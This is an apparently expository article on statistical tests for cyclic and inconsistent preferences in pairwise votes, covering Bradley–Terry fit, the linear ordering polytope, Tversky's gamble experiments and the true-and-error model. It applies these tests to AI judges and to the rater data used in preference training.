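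With m votes on a pair, the estimated log-odds has a variance of about 1/(m p(1 − p)), and the variances of the three terms add. At 100 votes per pair, the standard error of the sum is 0.38, so 2.15 is far larger than chance would explain. At 10 votes per pair, the standard error is 1.19, and 2.15 is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. If one item won every vote in a pair, its estimated log-odds would be infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a vote to each side.

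The log-odds round a triple can have a non-zero sum even when the majorities don't form a cycle. Singh and Davidov split any set of comparisons into a part that scores explain and a cyclic part. Suppose the scores contribute 1 to the log-odds of A over B and of B over C, and 2 to those of A over C, while a cyclic part of size β adds β to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and A over C are then 1 + β, 1 + β and 2 − β, and the sum round the triple is 3β. Strong stochastic transitivity holds up to β = 0.5, and the weak form holds up to β = 2. The majorities form a cycle only when β exceeds 2.

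### Goodness of fit

Fifty items have 19,600 triples. If an analyst tested each sum at the 5% level, about 980 would look significant by chance, so it is better to combine the evidence in one test. The standard way is to fit Bradley–Terry, compare each observed share p with the fitted share q, and add up

m(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

over all pairs. If the model is right and every pair has plenty of independent votes, the total follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the number of free scores, which is 3 − 2 = 1 for three items and 1,225 − 49 = 1,176 for fifty.

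In the running example, each observed vote share differs from its fitted value by 0.17, always in the direction of the cycle. With 100 votes per pair, the chi-squared statistic is about 34. This is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects a single shared ordering.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, measured how much detection power counting cycles loses. They simulated 30 items with 10 comparisons per pair and a cyclic part that involved only two triples. The comparisons were graded, like winning margins in sport, rather than yes-or-no votes. Counting majority cycles detected the cyclic part in 7.8% of simulations, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. Counting triples with a significant cyclic sum detected it in 49.6%, and adding up squared misfits over all pairs detected it in 81.8%. An analyst who knows which triples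 to suspect can do better with a test aimed at them, but in one simulation a test aimed at the wrong triples detected the cyclic part only 35% of the time, while the general test almost always detected it.

These tests work only if the compared pairs form closed loops. If voters compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, some set of scores always fits exactly. The same is true of any leaderboard that compares every system only with a single baseline. Very unequal numbers of votes per pair also weaken the tests, because many poorly measured pairs add noise. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations, calculating the misfit only from pairs with at least 10 comparisons raised the detection rate from 11% to 68%.

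They also applied the test to nine seasons of professional basketball, and it rejected fixed team scores in every season. But injuries and transfers can change a team's strength during a season, which also violates the model's assumptions. Differences in reliability among raters can violate them too. A poor fit shows that one fixed score per item and the chosen curve do not explain the votes, but it does not show that there are several orderings.

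### Simulating violations of strong stochastic transitivity

Chawla and colleagues use a test that applies to every random utility model in the narrow sense, whether or not the curve F that turns score gaps into shares is logistic.

1. Calculate each item's Borda score b, and sort the items by it.
2. For each triple in that order, i then j then k, calculate how far p(i,k) falls short of the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k), counting zero if it does not. The average over all triples is the observed deficit.
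3. Plot the pairwise shares against the Borda gaps b(i) − b(j), and fit the closest curve that never falls and passes through 1/2 at a gap of zero. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
4. Read a share for each pair off the curve, and use these shares to simulate as many votes on each pair as there were in the data.
5. Recalculate the deficit from the simulated votes, and repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of simulations with a deficit at least as large as the observed one.

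In the running example, the Borda order is ABC. The Borda gap is 0.05 for A over B, with a share of 0.70; 0.125 for B over C, with a share of 0.75; and 0.175 for A over C, with a share of 0.45. The deficit is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The closest non-falling curve is flat at 0.63 across all three gaps. With 100 votes per pair, the difference between two simulated shares has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a deficit of 0.30 almost never occurs by chance.

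Chawla and colleagues describe the test as an adaptation of Singh and Davidov's work. Both methods compare the data with what scores alone could produce. Singh and Davidov assume that the expected result of a comparison equals the gap between two scores, and they derive the distribution of the misfit mathematically. Chawla and colleagues let the expected result be any increasing function of that gap, and they obtain the distribution by simulation.

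The weak point is using Borda gaps in place of the unknown score gaps. An item with a higher score always has a higher expected Borda score, but equal score gaps need not produce equal Borda gaps. Chawla and colleagues justify the substitution with a Taylor expansion, which requires the scores to be close together relative to how sharply F bends. Over a short range F is nearly straight, so Borda gaps are nearly proportional to score gaps.

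For example, suppose ten items follow Bradley–Terry exactly, two with scores of 6 and 4 and the other eight spaced evenly from −1.75 to 1.75. A score gap of 2 always gives the better item a share of 0.88, but the Borda gap is 0.11 for the top two items and 0.33 for the items at 0.75 and −1.25. The items at 0.75 and −0.25 have a Borda gap between those two, 0.17, but the better item's share is only 0.73. No rising curve passes through all three points, so the simulated votes come from the wrong shares even though the data follow the model being tested. When the scores are widely spread, it is worth checking how often the test gives a false alarm by running all of it on votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model.

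If the approximation is sound, a rejection rules out a single set of scores with independent, identically distributed noise, but not a single ordering with noise that varies by item or pair. Chawla and colleagues found a rejection for nearly all their combinations of model and question set. They therefore overstate their result when they conclude that no single utility "however noisy" can explain the votes.

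A majority cycle is stronger evidence against one ordering, because a single ordering can produce a cycle only with unusual kinds of skewed noise. The analyst should accept a cycle only if separate tests show that each of its three shares exceeds one half. This takes far more data than testing the log-odds sum. In the running example, about a dozen votes per pair are enough for the sum to reach significance, but it takes about 270 votes to show that C's 55% share against A exceeds one half. The analyst should also choose the triple with one set of votes and test it with another, since the most circular-looking of 19,600 triples will look circular partly by luck.

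### Artefacts to exclude first

The way the votes were collected can produce the same violations.

| Artefact | How it can break transitivity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation order | A judge who picks the first option in close cases creates a cycle if A comes before B, B before C and C before A | Show every pair in both orders equally often, and repeat the test within each order |
| Prompt wording | Different wordings bring out different orderings | Use every wording for every pair, and repeat the test within each wording |
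| Labels | The judge favours an option because of its letter or number | Draw new labels at random, independently of the items |
| Forced choice between equals | Tied items form chance cycles | Collect repeated votes, and use tests based on the sizes of shares |
| Different raters on different pairs | Careful raters judge some pairs and careless raters others | Assign raters to pairs at random, and record who judged what |

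The test has to be redone from the Borda scores onward within each condition, because each condition may have its own ranking and number of votes. Chawla and colleagues did this for every combination of wording and presentation order, and the excess violations remained. If violations disappear once the wording is fixed, the pooled votes may still be a mixture of orderings, but the orderings differ by wording. That could matter a good deal to a company whose users phrase their questions in many ways, but it would be little evidence about whether the judge has several orderings when the question stays the same.

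Averaging votes over the two presentation orders removes a constant preference for the first position, but it can make a strong position bias look like a series of near-ties. If a judge always picks the first answer, each answer gets exactly half the votes on every pair. Reports should therefore include both the average and how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

Refusals need a similar check. Chawla and colleagues discard any output that names neither option, and they note that models often refuse difficult moral choices or say they are picking at random. If a model does this more on some pairs than others, its noise varies by pair, and votes from a single ordering can then fail the strong form.

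All the tests above also treat votes as independent, but ten people who each cast 100 votes provide less evidence about a population than 1,000 people who cast one vote each. When raters vote repeatedly, the simulation should resample whole raters, keeping each person's votes together.

### Cycles in the votes of AI judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots' responses to the same instruction. AlpacaEval normally compares every chatbot with one fixed baseline, so its votes can't form cycles. The researchers instead compared 20 chatbots directly with one another, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They showed each judge every pair of responses twice in each order and averaged its preferences.

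They then took four sets of three chatbots, with different gaps between the chatbots on the existing leaderboard. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive.

| First and second chatbot | Second and third chatbot | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | Far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Far apart | Close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
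| Close | Far apart | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Close | Close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures are close to the 25% that coin tosses would give, and they hardly depend on which chatbots are compared. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the responses swapped places, so its cycles are weak evidence of its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer cycles, and they were more common among chatbots of similar quality. Chance could produce this pattern, but so could conflicting criteria if they matter most when quality is similar. Some cycles remained on instructions where the order of the responses never changed a verdict, so position bias cannot explain all of them.

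When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no majority cycle among the 20 chatbots. The averaged preferences departed only slightly from what a single score per chatbot would predict. In their main example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a share of 0.68. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts a share of 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, and the observed share was 0.72. The log-odds around this triple sum to about 0.19 in absolute value, compared with 2.15 in the running example.

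The rankings still depended on which chatbot was the baseline. When each of the 20 chatbots was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of them had the same rank in all 20 rankings. Xu and colleagues attribute this to non-transitivity, but sampling error would also reorder chatbots with similar shares, and they do not report how much reordering a single-ordering model would produce with the same number of votes. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, with both methods adjusted for response length.

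Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, and letting it declare ties increased both.

Later judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge with a lower rate is not necessarily better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs dominate most measures of inconsistency but often matter least for recovering the overall ranking.

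### Removing cycles or keeping them

If cycles are errors, a developer may want to delete them before training a judge. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with votes from a larger AI judge, Qwen2.5-Max. For each question, they draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair of responses, and treat the pair as tied if the verdict changes with presentation order. They look for tangles, which are groups of at least three responses where you can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Within each tangle, they rank the responses by wins and delete the votes that disagree with this ranking, about 20% of the data overall.

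By this measure, 68% of responses in Qwen2.5-Max's test votes belonged to a tangle, but this figure is not comparable with the percentages above. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that the worst beats the best, all seven belong to one tangle, though only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. A tangle can also arise without any cycle of wins. If a judge prefers A to C but finds B too close to either to call, the arrows run both ways between A and B and between B and C. All three responses then count as non-transitive, although the votes can be fully explained by the ordering ABC and a limit on how small a difference the judge can detect.

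Yu and colleagues trained small judges on the full set of votes and on a filtered set with fewer contradictions. Filtering made the judges more consistent, reducing the average percentage of tangled responses from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of votes had little effect, so the improvement did not come just from using less data. But filtering hardly improved accuracy, as agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

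Cycles can also contain information that the filter removes. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses Condorcet's three equal groups to show that cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If Yu and colleagues' method received only the three majority verdicts from the running example, each item would have one win, and the method would treat all three as tied and delete every vote, removing the disagreement between the groups from the data.

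Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for a single judge, who can have circular preferences by choosing whichever option is better on most of several criteria, such as rigour, vividness and richness of detail. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which also filters out cycles, notes that this can discard valid preferences when the circularity is genuine, and suggests checking whether the same pattern recurs across samples.

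An easy check before deleting anything is to split the votes on each pair into two halves, find the cyclic triples in the first half, and count how many run in the same direction in the second. If the items are tied and each half has an odd number of votes on each pair, one in eight will. A much higher rate means the cycles are a stable feature of the votes, though they could still come from an artefact such as a fixed presentation order.

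### Votes without a stable preference behind them

Explaining a cycle as noise around one ordering, or as a mixture of several orderings, assumes that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations used to train language models do not reflect genuine preferences. Drawing on survey research since the 1960s, they distinguish genuine preferences from answers by people who have no opinion, preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and errors caused by the task itself.

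The evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. When the same annotator rated two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, because the similar prompts were not always equivalent.

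Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as reflecting no real preference, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

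Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But part of the difference could come from the filter itself. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 can hardly be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour people with extreme views.

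Guessing concentrated on certain pairs can look like disagreement between groups, so it helps to ask some raters the same question twice. A rater who follows a fixed ordering with a 10% error rate will repeat their answer 82% of the time, and one who guesses will do so 50% of the time.

Asking raters the same question again will not reveal that they interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can answer consistently, and their combined votes can still reflect a real mixture of orderings and form a real cycle. Separate reward models for the three groups would then be a poor remedy, because the annotators might agree once the instructions said which kind of help to judge.

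## Testing whether any mixture of orderings explains the votes

Some tables of vote shares cannot come from any mixture of orderings, even though mixtures can produce any pattern of majorities. An analyst who has rejected a single shared ordering can therefore test all mixtures at once, whatever the number of orderings and their weights.

### The triangle inequality

The comparisons A over B, B over C, and C over A form a cycle. Every ordering agrees with one or two of them. Agreeing with all three would rank A above itself, and so would disagreeing with all three, because the reversed comparisons also form a cycle.

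| Ordering | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| BCA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A mixture's shares are weighted averages of these rows, so their sum is a weighted average of the last column:

1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

The upper limit can also be written p(C,A) ≤ p(C,B) + p(B,A). This resembles the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined, hence the name.

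The shares in the running example sum to exactly 2 because the example contains only the first three orderings. Shares of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 sum to 2.7, which is above the limit of 2, so no mixture can produce them. If all three shares in a cycle are equal, each can be at most two thirds.

Errors at the same rate on every pair move the sum towards 1.5, so they cannot make a mixture fail the test. With 10% errors, the running example sums to 1.9. Bradley–Terry noise within groups cannot make a mixture fail either, because each Bradley–Terry group is itself a probability distribution over orderings.

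Error rates that differ between pairs can push the sum above 2 even when all raters share one ordering. Suppose everyone ranks A above B above C, but errs at rate e₁ on A against B, e₂ on B against C, and e₃ on A against C. The shares of votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A then sum to 2 − e₁ − e₂ + e₃, which exceeds 2 whenever e₃ is larger than e₁ and e₂ combined. Errors can also hide a real cycle. If every rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A but errs 35% of the time, the shares are 0.65 each and sum to 1.95, which a mixture of orderings could produce.

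### The linear ordering polytope

Each of the six rows in the table above is a corner of a cube whose three axes are the three shares. The cube's other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the perfect cycles, one in each direction. Mixtures fill the solid between the six corners in the table, which is the cube with a pyramid cut off at each of the other two. Mathematicians call this solid, and its equivalent for more items, the linear ordering polytope.

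For up to five items, a mixture of orderings can produce a table of vote shares exactly when every set of three items satisfies the triangle inequality. Five items form ten such sets, each with an upper and a lower limit, so there are 20 conditions to check. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* compares the fraction of all possible tables that mixtures allow with the fraction that weak stochastic transitivity allows.

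| Items | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixtures of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 5% |

With three items, two thirds of all tables pass the test, so passing is weak evidence for a mixture. The test is much stricter with five items.

With six items, votes can satisfy the triangle inequality even though no mixture of orderings explains them. Suppose D always beats B and C, E always beats A and C, and F always beats A and B, while every other pair splits evenly. Every set of three items satisfies the triangle inequality. But any ordering in a mixture would have to respect the unanimous votes, and no such ordering can place both A above D and B above E, because A above D, D above B, B above E and E above A would form a cycle. By the same argument, an ordering can satisfy at most one of "A above D", "B above E" and "C above F". Their shares in a mixture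 can therefore sum to at most 1, but the even splits require them to sum to 1.5.

A complete list of the conditions has 910 inequalities for six items, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. Nobody has a usable list for large numbers of items.

### Testing with a linear program

An analyst can avoid the list of inequalities by searching for the weights directly. Each ordering's weight must be zero or more, the weights must sum to 1, and for every pair, the orderings that place i above j must have a total weight of p(i,j). These conditions are linear, so standard software can either find weights that meet them or prove that none exist. If none exist, the analyst can minimise the average gap between the mixture's shares and the observed ones.

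This works well for small sets of items. Five items have 120 orderings and seven have 5,040, but ten have 3.6 million and fifty have about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

The same difficulty arises in proving that no mixture fits a table. One method assigns points to certain comparisons and finds the highest score any single ordering can get. The table's score is the sum of each comparison's points multiplied by its share. A mixture's score is an average of its orderings' scores, so it can't exceed the best ordering's score. For example, if each of the three comparisons in a circle is worth one point, the best ordering scores 2, but a table with shares of 0.90 scores 2.7, so no mixture fits it. Every table outside the polytope can be ruled out this way with some choice of points. But finding the best ordering for a given choice is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves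 every large case efficiently.

Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues (2022), in *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests*, avoid listing all the orderings by adding them one at a time. ("RUM" is short for random utility model, here in the broad sense.) Their practical algorithm, RUMRUNNER, works as follows:

1. Start with a list containing one ordering.
2. Find the weights on the listed orderings that minimise the average error.
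3. Use the solution to award points to each comparison. The points show where the current mixture falls short.
4. Search for an unlisted ordering that earns enough points to improve the fit, by starting from a random ordering and making small changes.
5. Add this ordering to the list and return to step 2. Stop when the search finds no more.

The result is always a real mixture, so its error is an upper limit on the table's distance from the polytope. Proving that no mixture does better requires an exact search in step 4. Almanza and colleagues could do this for a table of win rates between 35 *Street Fighter* characters, because only 28 of them still had points at stake, but not for ratings of 100 jokes. They also describe a version called RIPPLE that is guaranteed to come close to the lowest average error in polynomial time, but it relies on a method that is too slow in practice. Minimising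 the largest error on any pair, instead of the average, is NP-hard.

RUMRUNNER reproduced the election tables exactly, and its average error on the other data sets was at most about 0.001. The exact fit is less impressive because a table compiled from complete ranked ballots is always a mixture of orderings. A small average error can also hide large errors on a few pairs. Suppose three of 100 items form a cycle in which each beats the next with a share of 0.90, and a mixture fits every other pair perfectly. The three shares sum to 2.7, but no mixture of orderings can give a sum above 2, so the errors on those pairs must total at least 0.7. Averaged over all 4,950 pairs, that can be an error of only 0.00014. Analysts should therefore also report the largest error and check the triangle inequality on each set of three items.

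*Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to choices from sets of more than two items. Fitting a mixture with only a few orderings is a different problem that comes up when choosing a model.

### Allowing for sampling error

A small violation can be due to chance. If different raters judge each pair in the running example, with 100 votes per pair, the observed sum has a standard error of 0.08. The true sum is exactly at the limit of 2, so about half of all samples will exceed the limit even though a mixture produced the votes.

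When the observed table lies inside the polytope, some mixture of orderings fits it exactly and no significance test is needed. When it lies outside, the usual chi-square test doesn't apply, because the best-fitting mixture is on the surface of the polytope. If that point is on a flat face, away from any edge, the test statistic is zero in half of samples and follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in the other half. Near edges and corners, the correct distribution depends on the local shape of the polytope. Ordinary bootstrap resampling also fails there, so Si uses a modified method that controls the false-alarm rate wherever the true table lies.

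A one-sided test of the sum for a single set of three items gives a rough idea of how many votes are needed. Observed shares of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40 sum to 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.2. With 20 votes per pair, the standard error is 0.145, so the excess is not significant at the 5% level. The same excess would be significant with about 30 votes per pair.

### Tversky's experiment

The best-known test case is an experiment in the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a later version with updated prizes, the gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. The chance of winning differed by only 1 in 24 between neighbouring gambles, so Tversky expected people to ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. He expected them to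 choose the safer gamble when comparing the two extremes, because the difference in odds was too large to ignore. Anyone who chose this way would have circular preferences.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and selected the eight who seemed most prone to such choices. Each judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. He found violations of weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that people can have intransitive preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more appropriate statistical test and found that only one violation was significant.

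Regenwetter and colleagues objected that even a significant violation would not show intransitive preferences, because the person might be switching between orderings, as the adviser in their story does. They tested Tversky's data against the linear ordering polytope instead. Six of the eight participants had shares outside it, but only one was significantly outside at the 5% level, and another was borderline.

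The number of violated triangle inequalities was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence against a mixture of orderings, because several tiny violations can be weaker evidence than one moderate violation. One participant's votes violated six of the 20 inequalities, with a p-value of 0.34, while another's violated only one, with a p-value of 0.20.

They also reanalysed 107 pooled data sets from earlier studies. Twelve lay outside the polytope, but only four did so significantly, no more than chance would explain. Finally, they repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles, one with cash prizes and one with prizes such as films and sandwiches. Of the 54 resulting tables, only two lay significantly outside the polytope, and both came from the same student. Three other tables significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity but were consistent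 with a mixture of orderings, as in Condorcet's paradox, although chance alone could produce that many.

To check that the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen tables outside the polytope, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. This average gives little indication of how often the test rejects tables just outside the polytope, and the simulation did not cover raters with circular preferences whose pooled shares fall inside it.

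### The same shares from consistent and circular answers

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence for intransitive preferences was weak, but argued that shares were the wrong data to test. He imagined one person making all three comparisons in each of 100 blocks of trials.

| Answers within a block | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with ABC | 33 blocks | 0 |
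| Consistent with BCA | 34 blocks | 0 |
| Consistent with CAB | 33 blocks | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 blocks |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 blocks |
| **Share for A over B** | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Share for B over C** | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **Share for C over A** | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The person's answers are consistent in every block of the first example and circular in every block of the second. The shares are nearly identical in the two examples and satisfy the triangle inequality in both.

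The two perfect circles are the corners missing from the polytope, but the line between them passes through its middle. If a fraction q of blocks follows one circle and the rest follow the other, the three shares sum to 3q, so they satisfy the triangle inequality whenever q is between one third and two thirds.

Regenwetter and colleagues treated each vote as a separate draw from the mixture, which is why they put other choices between the comparisons. Under that assumption, a person with three equally weighted orderings would answer in a circle in one particular direction in (2/3)³ ≈ 30% of blocks, because the three votes in a block could come from different orderings. So circular answers within a block aren't enough to show that someone has circular preferences. But Birnbaum points out that the assumption can be tested with linked votes, and 66 circular blocks out of 100 would be far too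 many.

One student in the replication shows how much the choice of data can matter. On four of the gambles, the student's shares around a circle were 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, which sum to 3.35. A mixture allows a sum of at most 3, because an ordering can agree with at most three comparisons in a circle of four. The polytope test gave a p-value of about 0.1. The student also gave the complete circular pattern in 12 of 20 blocks, but independent draws from a mixture would produce it at most 31.6% of the time. At that rate, the probability of 12 or more such blocks is 0.008. Birnbaum is cautious about this result because he could have picked any four of the five gambles.

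He also found signs that votes were not independent. For 15 of the 18 students, answers from blocks close together in time agreed more often than answers from blocks far apart, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. The triangle inequality still holds under drift if the pairs are spread evenly over the session, because each vote still comes from some ordering. But drift makes p-values unreliable if they are calculated by assuming independent votes.

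Independence is easier to ensure when the rater is a language model. If each comparison is a fresh query with the same prompt and settings, earlier answers cannot affect later ones. Linked votes are then informative only if the comparisons within a block share something that can vary between blocks, such as a conversation or a sampled persona.

### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that each person has fixed preferences within a block, which may be consistent or circular, and that each answer has some chance of being wrong. The error rate can differ between pairs, but the errors are assumed to be independent.

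Asking the same question twice makes it possible to estimate the error rate. If a person errs at rate e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option the person really prefers. In an earlier experiment with 327 people, one pair of gambles produced these results: 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The switching rate of 22% implies an error rate of about 12%. If a fraction p truly prefers the safer gamble, the probability of choosing it twice is

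p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

and the best-fitting value of p is 0.72. The model fitted all ten pairs in this experiment. Treating each person's two answers as independent did not fit any of them. That second result is unsurprising when 327 different people are pooled, because people's tastes differ and tend to persist.

With three pairs, the same reasoning separates circular preferences from errors, because circles caused by errors rarely repeat. Suppose the error rate is 10% on each pair. A person whose true ordering is ABC will answer A over B, B over C and C over A only if they make a single error, on the last pair. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the probability of it happening twice is under 1%. A person who truly has those circular preferences will give these answers with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and will do so twice with probability 0.53.

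The model has ten unknowns, so it needs votes that are both linked and repeated. Three pairs allow eight true patterns, six consistent and two circular. Their weights sum to 1, which leaves seven unknown weights, and the other three unknowns are error rates. The pooled shares provide only three numbers, and one set of three linked votes per person provides seven. Two sets per person provide 63, enough to estimate all ten unknowns and test whether the model fits.

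### Raters who repeat the same circle

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied this method to an experiment in which 100 people compared 11 sets of three gambles, twice each. In the set with the strongest evidence, every prize was equally likely:

- X paid £15, £15 or £3.
- Y paid £10 whatever happened.
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

Twenty-six people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z both times. Nobody gave the opposite cycle both times, although Butler and Pogrebna had predicted it. They expected people to choose whichever gamble was more likely to pay more, much as one would with Efron's dice.

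The true-and-error model estimated that 51% of the participants truly had circular preferences on this set (95% confidence interval 40% to 62%), but it fitted the data poorly. 33 people gave the circular pattern only in the first round, while 13 gave it only in the second. Between the rounds, Butler and Pogrebna had asked everyone to rank the three gambles, which may have changed some people's preferences. The model fitted two other sets well, with estimates of 34% and 38%. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%. In an earlier study of gambles like Tversky's, the estimate was about 1% for one set of three.

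The triangle inequality can reveal little about individuals, as the full results for X, Y and Z show. In the first round, the shares for Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z were 0.77, 0.75 and 0.85, which sum to 2.37, well above the limit. In the second round they were 0.66, 0.50 and 0.59, which sum to 1.75, well within the limit. Yet 57 of the 100 people gave circular answers in the second round, 39 in one direction and 18 in the other. The two directions largely cancelled out when the votes were pooled.

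### Later reanalyses

Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. They compared mixtures with two specific models of circular choice, rather than testing only whether mixtures could be rejected. In one model, a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in odds. In the other, differences matter only above a threshold, as Tversky proposed. For about two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, one of the two models fitted well, fitted better than its rivals, and predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

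This result is more favourable to Tversky than the polytope test was. Data too sparse to reject every possible mixture can still support a model that makes precise predictions. But mixtures of orderings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity, so the two-thirds figure does not estimate how many people have circular preferences. Stronger evidence comes from Bayesian comparisons, which counted heavily against transitive models for most participants who clearly fitted the first model's circular version.

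Si compares mixtures with another explanation, a single ordering in which some pairs are hard to compare. For up to five items, mixtures always allow fewer tables than this alternative, so they are easier to refute. Yet in the snack experiment and in another on judging the similarity of images, mixtures explained more of the real data while rejecting more randomly generated data, so greater flexibility cannot explain their better performance. Si's framework also covers populations in which people both hold different orderings and find some pairs harder to compare. This combination can explain some tables that neither account explains alone.

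### How to interpret the result

If a table lies significantly outside the polytope, no fixed mixture of orderings could have produced it without additional noise, and adding more groups won't remove the violation. Circular preferences in individual raters can cause a violation, but so can uneven error rates or the way the votes were collected. After ruling out problems with the data collection, an analyst can let error rates vary between pairs, or ask the same raters all three questions twice and check whether the same people repeat the same circle.

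If the table passes, some mixture of orderings could have produced the pooled votes. Individual raters may still have inconsistent preferences, since opposite circles can cancel. A mixture may also be unnecessary, since votes from a single Bradley–Terry model pass too. The case for a mixture is much stronger if a single shared ordering has already failed and linked votes contain few circles that repeat. Even then, many different mixtures may fit the same shares equally well, so passing doesn't identify which orderings the raters hold.

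## What pairwise votes can reveal about the groups

Even a mixture that matches every pairwise share exactly may describe the wrong groups. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its parameters, apart from which group gets which name. Whether a mixture of orderings is identifiable depends on what the analyst assumes about the groups and on whether the data show which votes came from the same rater.

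### Different groups with identical shares

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models for several groups of raters, gives an example with four items. In one population, half the raters rank the items ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. In both populations, everyone prefers A and B to C and D, and the raters split evenly between A and B and between C and D, so all six pairwise shares are the same in the two populations.

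Rankings of three items don't separate the two populations either. Each entry in the table shows two rankings, each given by half the raters.

| Items ranked | Raters hold ABCD or BADC | Raters hold ABDC or BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC |
| A, B, D | ABD, BAD | ABD, BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD, ADC | ACD, ADC |
| B, C, D | BCD, BDC | BCD, BDC |

The populations differ only in which preferences go together. Raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second. No ranking of three items covers both comparisons, but a ranking of all four does, as do two linked votes, one on A against B and one on C against D.

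Many other mixtures give the same shares. The shares are the same for any t from 0 to 1/2 if ABCD and BADC each have weight t, and ABDC and BACD each have weight 1/2 − t. At t = 1/4, knowing a rater's preference between A and B doesn't help predict their preference between C and D.

The same problem arises when the pairs come from different prompts. Suppose raters choose between a cautious and a bold answer to each of two prompts. If the data doesn't show which votes came from the same rater, a developer can't tell whether the raters who want caution on the first prompt also want it on the second, or even whether a cautious group exists.

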